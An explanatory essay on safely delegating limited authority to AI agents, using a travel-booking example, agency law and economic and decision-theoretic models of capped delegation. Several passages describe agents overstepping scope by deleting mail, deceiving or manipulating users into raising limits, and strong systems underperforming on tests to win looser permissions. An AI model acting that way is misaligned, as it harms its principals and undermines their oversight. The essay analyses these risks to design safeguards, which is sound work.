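# Conditions for Safe Bounded Delegation of Decisions to AI Systems

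## What it means to give an AI system limited authority to decide

Bounded delegation means that a person or institution, called the principal, gives an AI system authority to make certain decisions on its behalf, within stated limits, and can withdraw that authority. The system is usually an AI agent, a program built around a language model that produces text and also uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file.

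People let lawyers, brokers and travel agents decide things for them long before AI existed, and agency law sets the limits of their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this legal idea to AI agents. They quote the American Law Institute's definition, under which an agent consents to act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, so that someone has to answer for the result.

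Suppose Marta, a consultant, connects an AI assistant to her work inbox and a saved travel account. She lets it sort her mail, draft replies and book her business trips, and she caps spending at $4,000 a trip. The cap comes from an example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. In the example, a user asks for a trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations before booking anything. Whether Marta is better off than if she had booked the trip herself depends partly on how well the assistant chooses flights, but also on what the limits cover, whether software enforces them, and whether she understood them when she agreed.

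### Four arrangements

Engineers were using scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation and Parasuraman and co-authors later refined. Four arrangements are enough to describe who decides about Marta's flight.

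The assistant *informs* when it lists the available flights and leaves her to compare them. It *recommends* when it picks one flight and explains why. It *acts after approval* when it fills in the booking and waits for her to approve it. This runtime approval covers one action, just before the agent takes it. The assistant *acts alone within limits* when she has told it in advance to book any direct flight that fits the cap, and she learns of the purchase from the confirmation. Advance permission for a whole class of actions is called a standing rule.

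The biggest step is from advising to executing. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, holds that a system giving advice influences decisions but exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something around it. The report also concedes that components which filter, rank or route decisions can shape outcomes without formally making them. If the assistant shows Marta three flights out of forty, she keeps formal authority, the official right to decide, but loses some real authority, meaning actual control over what is decided.

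Keeping the AI in an advisory role therefore does not guarantee that the person governs the decision. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that self-government consists of competence and values that are really one's own, and that AI advice can weaken both. Most AI systems give no warning when they are failing, so users cannot tell when to rely on an answer. Users may also lose skills or never develop them. In one study cited in the paper, students wrote better peer feedback with AI prompts and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. As Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, the study did not look at long-term effects, so it is better evidence of dependence on the tool than of lost skill.

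*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles describe how a whole agent works, whereas the four arrangements describe single decisions, so one assistant can work under several. Marta's assistant might summarize a client's complaint, recommend a hotel, ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket and book trains unprompted. The observer role goes further than bounded delegation should, because it leaves the user only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and an agent that never consults anyone cannot hand back a hard case.

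### Capability, permission and authority

Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step. The same caution applies to three ideas that people easily run together. Capability is what a system can do, permission is what its software lets it do, and authority is what the principal agreed to. (An agent's reach, the range of decision problems and options it can get access to, is a further matter, since a new tool or account can widen it without any change in the model.)

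Marta asked her assistant only to sort her email. The assistant is able to delete messages because the model can operate the mail tool, and if her mail service grants reading, archiving and deleting as one bundle, it also has permission to delete them. Deleting a message would still be an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the principal did not authorize, whether or not it does harm.

Zhang and colleagues open with a similar case. A user asks an agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The deleted messages all turn out to be promotions, but the researchers still count this as a breach because it erodes the user's control and her trust, and because in professional settings she may have to answer for what the agent did. Such a breach matters even if delegation is judged purely by results, because Marta cannot know beforehand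 which oversteps will be harmless. If she has to check every one afterwards, she has gained little by delegating.

An assistant can also have authority without permission. Marta may want the assistant to rebook a missed connection, but the travel account blocks changes after check-in. This stalls the task, which is annoying but easier to notice than permission without authority. The latter is to be expected because software expresses authority through credentials and access settings. Bucci and Lu point out that these record a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions of the original grant. An agent can therefore stay within its settings and still depart from what the principal meant.

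The principal's own words do not always settle the question either. Conventional software draws a binary line between what a user may and may not do, but agents receive most of their authority in ordinary language. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects its models to fill in missing details while controlling real-world side effects. In one scenario from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), the user asks for a meeting to be moved to 3 PM. In the paired scenario, the proposed calendar edit is the same, but the user has asked only for a review of conflicts. Three computer-science students judged 12 such pairs, and in 8 of them the majority thought the agent should go ahead even when the instruction had asked for something narrower. Three students cannot represent principals in general, and the pairs come from only three families of scenario. Still, the result suggests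 that a principal who wants a firm boundary should state it, because even careful readers may infer authority that the words do not grant.

### What a scope can limit

The scope of a delegation is the decisions and actions the principal has authorized. OpenAI's document requires the scope to specify which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. The document recommends writing the scope down in a record with fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Marta's record might look like this.

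| Dimension | Marta's limit |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Sort and archive mail, draft replies, book flights, trains and hotels; no sending or deleting of mail |
| Money or stakes | At most $4,000 a trip |
| Duration | Until the end of June, or earlier if she withdraws it |
| Data | Inbox, calendar and travel account; no client contracts |
| Reversibility | Refundable bookings under a standing rule; nonrefundable ones need runtime approval |
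| Onward delegation | A hotel-search agent may see dates and district, but no mail or payment details |
| Escalation | Hand back any trip that will not fit the cap, and any conflict between meetings |

A spending cap is the easiest of these limits to enforce, but it prevents less than it seems to. Twenty trips at $3,900 each would all comply. A reply that concedes a point in a contract dispute is free to send but could lose Marta the client, which is why Tomašev and colleagues list the severity of failure separately from expense. Limits on data can also be finer than yes or no. An agent might be allowed to read certain records but not change them.

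Delegations often limit both money and time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority lapses. The owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. OpenAI requires every scope to have a shutdown timer. An owner may revoke authority while a payment is going through, so the rules must specify in advance whether that payment completes.

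Reversibility deserves its own row because the same instruction can cover acts with very different consequences. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is hard to undo. Pochampally contrasts two ways of following an identical instruction to clean up: moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and deleting it permanently. OpenAI wants the assistant to check even when the user explicitly asks it to delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to archive them instead, and should show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Deleting the emails at once counts as a violation. That is debatable, because the user did authorize the deletion and a second question takes up her time. The rule makes sense only if mistakes in bulk deletion are common or serious enough to justify the interruption.

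When an agent passes work to another agent, the principal can no longer see part of the delegation chain. If each agent in the chain grants slightly more access than the task needs, the excess can add up. OpenAI requires sub-agents to operate under the same scope and to obey stop requests. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an agent passes on only the access the sub-task requires. The stricter rule is better for Marta, since a hotel search doesn't require access to her inbox.

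Escalation means handing a decision back to a person instead of making it. Pochampally distinguishes two reasons an agent may need to escalate. It may lack a fact (which Thursday?) or permission (may I buy the nonrefundable fare?), and learning the fact does not give it permission. When a system cannot establish that an action is authorized, Bucci and Lu would have it decline by default. But asking can cause problems besides delay. OpenAI warns that constant confirmations could train users to approve everything. Tomašev and colleagues compare this effect to alarm fatigue and would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, reserving case-by-case approval for high-stakes decisions.

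OpenAI's standard for behavior allows no exceptions to a scope the parties have agreed on, even when an out-of-scope action appears to serve the user's interest. If an out-of-scope $4,050 fare would save Marta a night in a hotel, the system should ask her before buying it. The company states that its production models do not yet fully meet this standard.

### Manipulation and the consent behind the limits

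The assistant can legitimately ask Marta to raise the cap, but some ways of asking are not legitimate. Showing her the current fares and suggesting $4,600 is persuasion, because it offers reasons and evidence that she can check. Holding back a booking she needs tonight until she lifts the cap is coercion, because it restricts her options by force. Reporting that no cheaper hotel exists after finding three is deception, because it deliberately creates a false belief. Sending the request at eleven at night with a countdown and a line about how let down her client will feel is manipulation if it works by bypassing or weakening her reasoning, even if everything in the request is accurate.

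This is a working definition, and philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the theories into roughly three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has counterexamples. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their targets notice, while counting any non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. Including the *weakening* of reasoning lets the definition cover pressure that openly wears a person down, but this makes its boundary blurry. Some philosophers think the boundary is blurry anyway and that no set of conditions will capture every instance.

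*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition, but it classes manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, opposed to rational persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. It also describes manipulation as deliberate, which is an awkward requirement for software. Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids having to decide whether a language model intends anything, and the paper's measurements also avoid this in practice. They cover propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. The two correspond to different harms, because an attempt to get around someone's judgment wrongs them even if it fails, while the damage from a bad decision depends on the attempt succeeding.

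Presentation is a harder case because an assistant has to list flights in some order, just as a surgeon has to give either a survival rate or a death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the defense that deliberate framing is acceptable because some framing is unavoidable. It points out that bumping into people is inevitable in a crowded subway car, but shoving a rival out of the door is still wrong. By the same reasoning, having to rank flights doesn't justify ranking them to exploit Marta's fatigue.

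Manipulation matters to delegation because every limit in Marta's record rests on her consent. She can raise the cap, extend the end date, or turn runtime approvals into a standing rule. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, and the same worry applies here. An assistant that shapes her choices could loosen its limits one by one without ever taking an out-of-scope action, and a log of its actions would show only compliance. Even a cap enforced in software offers no protection once Marta has lifted it. Feng and colleagues raise as an open question whether a misaligned agent, one whose objectives run against its user's, might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. A booking service could produce the same pressure without any dramatic misalignment, by tuning its assistant to maximize sales.

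### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Formal models can show under which assumptions a limit makes delegation worthwhile. Automated tests run an agent in a simulated inbox or shop and record whether it stays within its scope when nothing physically stops it from leaving. Trials compare outcomes, so they can show whether decisions improve when people delegate them. Researchers have to watch people in experiments to learn how they word their instructions and supervise an agent. Experiments and audits on manipulation test whether systems use manipulative techniques and whether people change their minds or behavior as a result. Records of real use show what principals delegate in practice and what goes wrong when they do. Proposed standards and laws specify which limits and disclosures developers and deployers would have to provide.

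## How a limit can make delegation worthwhile in economic models

In the economics of delegation, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. If Marta's assistant knew no more about hotels than she does, letting it choose would only save her time, and if it shared her aims exactly, she would need no limits. In the standard problem, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1977, the principal cannot pay the agent for good choices, but she can fix in advance which actions it may choose from, called the delegation set. The agent then picks the action it likes best from that set.

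*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. An AI system's preferences can be read as shorthand for a coherent pattern of choices, which is all the model requires.

### The standard case

Suppose the right amount to spend on one of Marta's trips is equally likely to be anywhere between $1,200 and $5,200. It depends on fares, distances and whether a trade fair has filled the hotels. The assistant can look these up, but Marta doesn't have time to. The assistant comes from a booking service that earns commission, and it always aims to spend $1,200 more than the right amount. Spending too little also hurts Marta, because she arrives late or sleeps badly before a meeting.

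Economists rescale such a range to run from 0 to 1. The state θ is the action that is best for the principal. The agent's favorite action is θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and θ, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Marta's assistant has a bias of 0.3, since $1,200 is three tenths of the $4,000 range.

If Marta decides without looking anything up, her best choice is the midpoint, $3,200 for every trip. Her expected loss is then the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12 or about 0.083. If she delegates without limits, the assistant misses by b every time and her loss is b², or 0.090, which is slightly worse than deciding without looking anything up.

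Now let her set a cap c. The assistant still chooses θ + b when the cap allows it, which happens when θ is below c − b. In every higher state it chooses c. Adding up the losses over both ranges gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of this expression is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 − b. With that cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.3, this is 0.054, which is lower than the loss under either alternative.

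*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition that explains why. The best cap is the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had hit it. For Marta the best cap is 0.7, or $4,000. The assistant hits it whenever the right amount is above $2,800, and the amounts between $2,800 and $5,200 average $4,000. On cheaper trips the cap has no effect, and she still overpays by $1,200.

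| Bias b | Best cap | Loss if principal decides uninformed | Loss under unlimited delegation | Loss under best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 1/2, the best cap has fallen to the action Marta would choose by herself. The assistant always takes that action, so Marta gains nothing by delegating.

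Instead of a cap, she could forbid a middle range, say everything between $2,800 and $3,600. An assistant aiming inside that range would move to the nearer edge. The moves up and down cancel out on average, so the bias stays the same, but the errors become more scattered and the squared loss grows. As Ball and Gao recount, Holmström proved that the best set of permitted actions is an unbroken interval when the state is uniform, the loss quadratic and the bias constant. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that an interval remains best if the bias changes with the state, unless it changes too steeply, in which case the best set contains just two actions. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterized the best set more generally and found that an interval is optimal when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's.

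In this model, having the assistant recommend a figure and then deciding for herself is no safer for Marta than delegating with a well-set cap, as long as the bias is below 1/2. She knows that the assistant aims high, so she marks its figures down, and an assistant that expects the markdown inflates them further. As a result, only vague messages are credible. At a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for states under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. Her expected loss is then 0.031, three times her loss under unlimited delegation. Once the bias reaches 0.25, she can learn nothing from the assistant's messages.

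*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) cites a related result from Dessein (2002): delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But the case against advice depends on the agent slanting its reports as well as its choices. If the assistant reported fares and distances accurately, Marta could correct for its hotel preferences, and advice would be better than delegation, apart from the time it would take her.

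### Formal and real authority

Marta may keep the right to decide without actually controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attribute this gap to information. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate several projects that look alike at first, and each learns either everything or nothing. The principal picks the project she prefers if she learns the facts, and otherwise approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

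Suppose Marta learns the facts in 20% of decisions and the assistant in 70%, and the option it would choose is worth 60% as much to her as the one she would choose. She then chooses for herself in 20% of decisions and approves the assistant's proposal in 56% (0.8 × 0.7). In the rest, neither knows enough to act. Her expected benefit is 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.6, or about 54% of the best possible. If she gave up the right to overrule the assistant, this would fall to 48%, because she could no longer choose her own option when both know the facts and she disagrees with the assistant.

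Aghion and Tirole argue that giving up the right to overrule an agent is worthwhile mainly because it gives the agent more reason to investigate. That is plausible for an employee, but how hard an AI system searches depends on its training and computing budget, and there is no obvious reason for it to search harder because Marta has waived a veto. Ball and Gao's main result also depends on the agent's incentive to investigate. They find that when gathering information takes effort, the principal may do better to ban the option the agent would choose without searching, and that a slightly biased agent can serve her better than an unbiased one. Unless an AI system's effort responds to its limits, neither argument applies to it, and the main benefit of giving up the veto is the time Marta saves.

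But a veto is worth little to a principal who has no time to use it. Aghion and Tirole show that principals with too many subordinates lose real authority, and that urgent decisions get only a cursory check. They mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and then have to approve it. An agent might even gain by submitting a proposal late if the principal would otherwise reject it, although the principal could learn to treat lateness as a warning.

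The paper also suggests two ways for formal authority to affect the outcome. An uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful options, so Marta could refuse to approve any hotel before seeing its cancellation terms. Alternatively, the agent can act without approval while the principal keeps the power to reverse the decision at a cost. If Marta could cancel a booking for an $80 fee, she would do so only when the mistake would cost her more than $80.

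*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar test for research teams that include AI. Human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation.

### Limits that the vendor sets

Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, extends the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager signs off on the result. But a vendor has trained the system, and the company can neither observe nor renegotiate that training. Park calls this stacked delegation, and calls the range of recommendations that the system can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set". In terms of the capped model, Marta chooses a delegation set, and the assistant uses only the part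 that the vendor's training leaves open.

To probe this range, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. One option in each dilemma fits vendors' published safety and ethical aims. Four models answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral form and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, impending bankruptcy and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favored the vendor-aligned option chose the other in most of its answers under pressure.

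Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before post-training, which includes alignment, and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60, and neither did so in a dilemma about physical safety or honesty. In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups of stakeholders in eight decisions. The base model ranked shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After post-training, those shares were 28% and 42%. Post-training changed which stakeholders the model favored, but left its rankings almost as far from equal weighting as before.

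The Llama comparison is the strongest evidence because the two versions share an architecture, although it cannot separate the effect of alignment from the rest of post-training. The reversal rates also cover different dilemmas, since the base model favored the vendor-aligned option in only 10 of the 20. Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the experiment, which used deliberately simple prompts that applied pressure without supplying new facts about the dilemma. A laboratory report showing the contamination to be harmless might have changed the answers. Rigidity is also not always a fault, since many principals would want a system that still recommends halting production after someone mentions shareholders. Park is more convincing in advising companies to test a system's range before giving it authority and again after every model update, because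 an update can change the range even when the company's own settings stay the same.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI systems

In the capped model, the principal knows the agent's bias, b, but buyers of AI agents rarely do. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports on 1,000 simulated purchases per product category, with the products' positions shuffled each time. The biases differed between AI models, so switching models can change b. The bias may also depend on the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes agents that recommend more expensive options when a user's data suggest wealth, even if the user has told them not to optimize for wealth.

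The cap can still help when the estimate of the bias is wrong. A cap of 0.7 is best for a bias of 0.3, but it beats deciding uninformed for any upward bias below about 0.42. At a bias of 0.5, the loss is 0.101, and Marta would do better deciding for herself. Mistaking the direction of the bias is worse. If the assistant aimed $1,200 too low, the $4,000 cap would never bind, and she would lose the full 0.090. She would need a minimum hotel standard instead.

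Theory gives some support for simple limits when an agent's bias is unknown. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for all agents is best if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors hurt her disproportionately. Bergemann and colleagues ask whether tests before deployment could do better, given that a capable system can underperform on a test but cannot fake abilities it lacks. If more capable systems are less biased, testing lets the designer do as well as if she knew each system's bias and capability. If they are more biased, testing doesn't help, because a strong system could underperform to get the looser limits meant for weak ones, and the best she can do is give every system the same permissions.

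Marta could also adjust the cap as she learns, as in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026). But when the assistant spends up to the $4,000 cap, its choice looks the same whatever its bias, so she can learn how far it overspends only from the cheaper trips.

The agent's values may differ from the principal's in ways she cannot describe, not just by a bias of unknown size. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every kind of decision would then require near-perfect alignment. Limiting the number of cases still bounds the harm. In an example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), 30% of patients need a treatment, and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%. She should give the AI only enough information to single out 10% of patients. An aligned AI then picks 10% who need the treatment, and a hostile one picks 10%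 who don't. In the paper's benchmark case, each unit of protection reduces the possible benefit by one unit.

The model also assumes that the agent cannot exceed the limit. A cap in the payment software comes close to meeting this assumption, but an instruction in a prompt may not. Imperfect enforcement alone would not overturn the result. If the assistant ignored the cap on a random half of all trips, Marta's expected loss would be 0.072, still below 0.083. That is only because the model's unrestrained agent never errs by more than $1,200. Errors such as deleting her mail or conceding a point in a contract dispute have no such maximum, so the limit on these actions has to hold every time. The model also covers only one dimension of the decision, which here is price. A price cap leaves the assistant free to pick whichever $3,900 trip pays the highest commission, and Marta would need a separate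 rule to prevent that.

The last assumption is that the agent cannot change what the principal wants. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) points to research on how recommender systems' incentives and AI advice can affect preferences. Suppose the assistant gradually persuades Marta that an extra $1,200 a trip is worth spending. The model would then count the assistant as perfectly aligned, with zero bias and no need for a cap, because it would measure bias against her new preferences. Measured against her old ones, her loss is back to 0.090, worse than if she had never delegated. Experiments are needed to determine whether people really do come to adopt an agent's preferences. If they do, Marta should check something the assistant did not select, such as her own receipts from past trips, before she raises the cap.

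## Delegating under uncertainty about an AI system's accuracy and values

Marta may not know how far the assistant's aims differ from hers, and the assistant may also be wrong about the facts, which the capped model does not allow for. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., December 2025) analyzes delegation under both kinds of uncertainty. It describes an agent by its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach. Marta's assistant might know which hotels overbook, favor the ones that pay commission, and see corporate rates that she cannot.

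Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegating a particular kind of decision to an AI system can make sense even if the system is imperfectly aligned with the principal. People already make a similar trade when they hire financial advisers, whose fees they would rather not pay but whose advice is worth more than the fee. Only universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision, requires near-perfect alignment.

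### Delegating every decision

Suppose first that the assistant shares Marta's values and differs from her only in its beliefs. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff that depends on the state of the world. If Marta delegates, the assistant picks the option that looks best given its beliefs. Universal delegation makes sense for her only if, in every decision problem, she expects at least as high a payoff from the assistant's choice as from any option she could pick herself.

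Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proved that this holds exactly when she totally trusts the assistant. Let A(X) be the assistant's estimate of some quantity X, and let E be Marta's own expectation. Total trust means that

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If she learns only that the assistant's estimate is at least t, her own estimate must then also be at least t.

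A single exception is enough to rule out delegating every decision. Suppose that when the assistant expects a rebooking to save $200 or more, Marta thinks the true saving averages $150. If the assistant chooses between the rebooking and a certain $180, it takes the rebooking whenever its estimate is $200 or more, and she expects to lose $30 each time. If its other estimates are all below $180, it takes the $180 in every other case, so she would do better to take the $180 herself every time. The same construction works for any quantity the assistant overestimates in this way, whether it concerns hotels, share prices or a client's mood.

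Total trust about a single quantity is much easier to achieve. Dorst and colleagues show that it is equivalent to expecting the other party's estimate to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The assistant's good record of forecasting fares could therefore justify trusting it about fares.

Herrmann and colleagues then allow values to differ as well. Call a particular combination of beliefs and values the assistant might have its profile. Let u be Marta's utility, and let A and v be the assistant's expectation and utility under a given profile. Their Theorem 3.4 states that universal delegation is rational for her if and only if, for every profile and every pair of acts a and b,

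if E[u(a) | profile] > E[u(b) | profile], then A[v(a)] > A[v(b)].

Suppose Marta learned exactly what the assistant believes and wants. Whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the assistant must prefer it too. It also follows that if the assistant thinks one event more likely than another, she must think it at least as likely after learning the assistant's profile. She must be ready to adopt the assistant's view on everything once she learns it, even if she disagrees beforehand.

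The proof shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose that under one possible profile, a bias toward commission, the assistant would choose b where Marta would choose a. We can then construct two options whose results differ only under this profile. The choice between them matters only when Marta and the assistant disagree, so delegating it can only leave her worse off.

This construction relies on a condition called richness, which lets any two acts be combined into a third, such as "do a if the assistant likes commission, otherwise do nothing". The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it may break ties either way, and that some acts guarantee a better or a worse result in every state. Marta's actual options don't include all such combinations, since no hotel offers her a room on terms that depend on her assistant's hidden motives. The theorem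 therefore rules out trusting the assistant with every conceivable decision, but delegating a long list of ordinary tasks may require less agreement. Both theorems take Marta's beliefs about the assistant as given, so if she overrates it, she may meet their conditions and still lose by delegating.

### Delegating one kind of decision

The paper's example of limited delegation is a bet that costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and the agent's probability will be either 60% or 40%. She considers the agent severely underconfident, so she would be certain of rain if she learned that its probability was 60%, and certain of a dry day if she learned that it was 40%.

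At a price of 50 cents, she expects to gain nothing by deciding for herself. The agent buys the bet only when it assigns rain a 60% probability, which she believes happens only when it will rain, so delegating is worth 25 cents to her. At 40 cents or less the agent always buys, and above 60 cents it never does, which is what she would have done anyway. She therefore doesn't expect to lose by delegating at any price.

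The principal and the agent still disagree. If the price is 90 cents and the agent's probability is 60%, the agent refuses a bet that the principal would now take. This does her no harm, because without the agent she would have refused it too. The agent's refusal would harm her if the bet also cost 90 cents but was void unless the agent's probability was 60%. She would accept that bet and expect to make 5 cents, but the agent would refuse it. A principal who delegates only ordinary rain bets never faces this bet, but universal delegation would include it.

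She would do better still to ask the agent for its probability and then place the bet herself. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a weather forecaster whose listener assigns a probability of 70% after hearing a forecast of 75%. Letting the forecaster choose the bets is better than relying on the listener's initial opinion, but the listener does better than either by hearing the forecast and then choosing. As with advice in the capped model, this requires honest reports and time.

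The rain bet is limited evidence for tolerating misalignment because the agent in it shares the principal's values. Herrmann and colleagues call it a case of "epistemic disagreement" in the version published in July 2026. The general theory of trust on one topic is also incomplete. In 2021, Dorst and colleagues conjectured that totally trusting someone about a question is enough to justify delegating every decision that depends on its answer, but they did not prove it.

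### An agent with better information and different values

To examine differing values, the paper considers a principal, Alice, who can open a box or leave it shut. The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. On her own, Alice opens it because the contents average 2. Bob, the agent, first looks into a different box and learns one value that Alice's box does not hold. But opening Alice's box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

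The paper lists 12 equally likely cases. The table below arranges them in two columns, one for each bias, and adds a third column for an unbiased Bob. Bob opens the box whenever his estimate plus his bias is above zero.

| In the box | Bob has seen | His estimate of the contents | Alice's payoff, bias +4 | Alice's payoff, bias −3 | Alice's payoff, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
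| −5 | 8 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | | | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Over the 12 cases Alice earns an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, slightly less than the 2.00 she would earn alone. With a bias of +4 Bob opens every time, so his information is wasted and she still earns 2.00. With a bias of −3 he opens only when he has seen the −5 elsewhere, and he passes up too many good boxes. An unbiased Bob would earn her about 2.33. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is unbiased with probability p and that otherwise the two biases are equally likely. Delegating is then worth 2.33p + 1.92(1 − p), which is more than 2.00 when p is above 20%, so she can have reason to delegate even if she thinks it quite likely that Bob's values differ from hers.

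Any bias from −1.5 to just under 1 does her no harm, because it is too small to change any of Bob's yes-or-no decisions. Misalignment is therefore less harmful in this example than it would be in many real tasks. In the capped model, every extra dollar of bias raises spending until it reaches the cap, and an assistant choosing among forty flights is closer to that case. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only yes-or-no gambles and leave richer decisions to future work.

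### Reach and decisions not yet known

Marta has to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues handle this with a scoring rule for gambles that an agent can accept or refuse, where refusing always pays 0. Let π(ω) be the probability the principal gives to state ω, g(ω) what gamble g pays in that state, and μ the probability distribution over the gambles that might arise. The loss L measures mistakes, which are losing gambles accepted and winning gambles refused. The gain G measures winning gambles accepted. Each adds up the amounts at stake:

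L = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g), over the mistakes in each state

G = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g), over the winning gambles accepted in each state

S = L − G

A lower net score S is better. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, she can compare their losses alone, which gives the same answer as comparing expected payoffs. If they would face different gambles, the rule is to delegate when the agent's S on its gambles is no higher than the principal's S on hers.

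In the box example, Alice's loss is 20/12 and her gain 44/12, so her score (loss minus gain) is −2.00. Bob's loss is 21/12. The paper gives his gain as 32/12 and his score as −0.92, but that sum omits a 3 and an 8 that appear in its 12-row table. Including them raises his gain to 43/12 and changes his score to −1.83. The table also counts the losses Bob avoids by leaving the box shut as gains, although the formal definition of gain does not include them. Without them, his gain is 33/12 and his score −1.00. All three of Bob's scores are worse than Alice's, so the verdict against delegating still holds. Comparing plain expected payoffs gives the same verdict.

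To isolate the effect of reach, the paper gives Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values. Alice can access three boxes, whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can access those three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. Each draws one of their available boxes at random and opens it unless its average is negative. Alice's net score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57. Alice's expected payoff is 0.67 a box on her own and 1.90 through Bob, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged 1.20 a box.

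Reach can also make delegation worse. If Bob's two extra boxes averaged −3, he would leave them shut, but Alice's expected payoff would fall to 0.40 because two boxes in five would be worthless to her. If he also had the +4 bias, he would open all five and she would lose 1.13 a box on average. For Marta, connecting a new account can likewise turn a worthwhile delegation into a bad one. Conversely, Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to harm the principal could be worth using if the worst of its options were better than the best of hers. They give high-stakes automated negotiations as an example of situations that an AI system may enter and a person would not.

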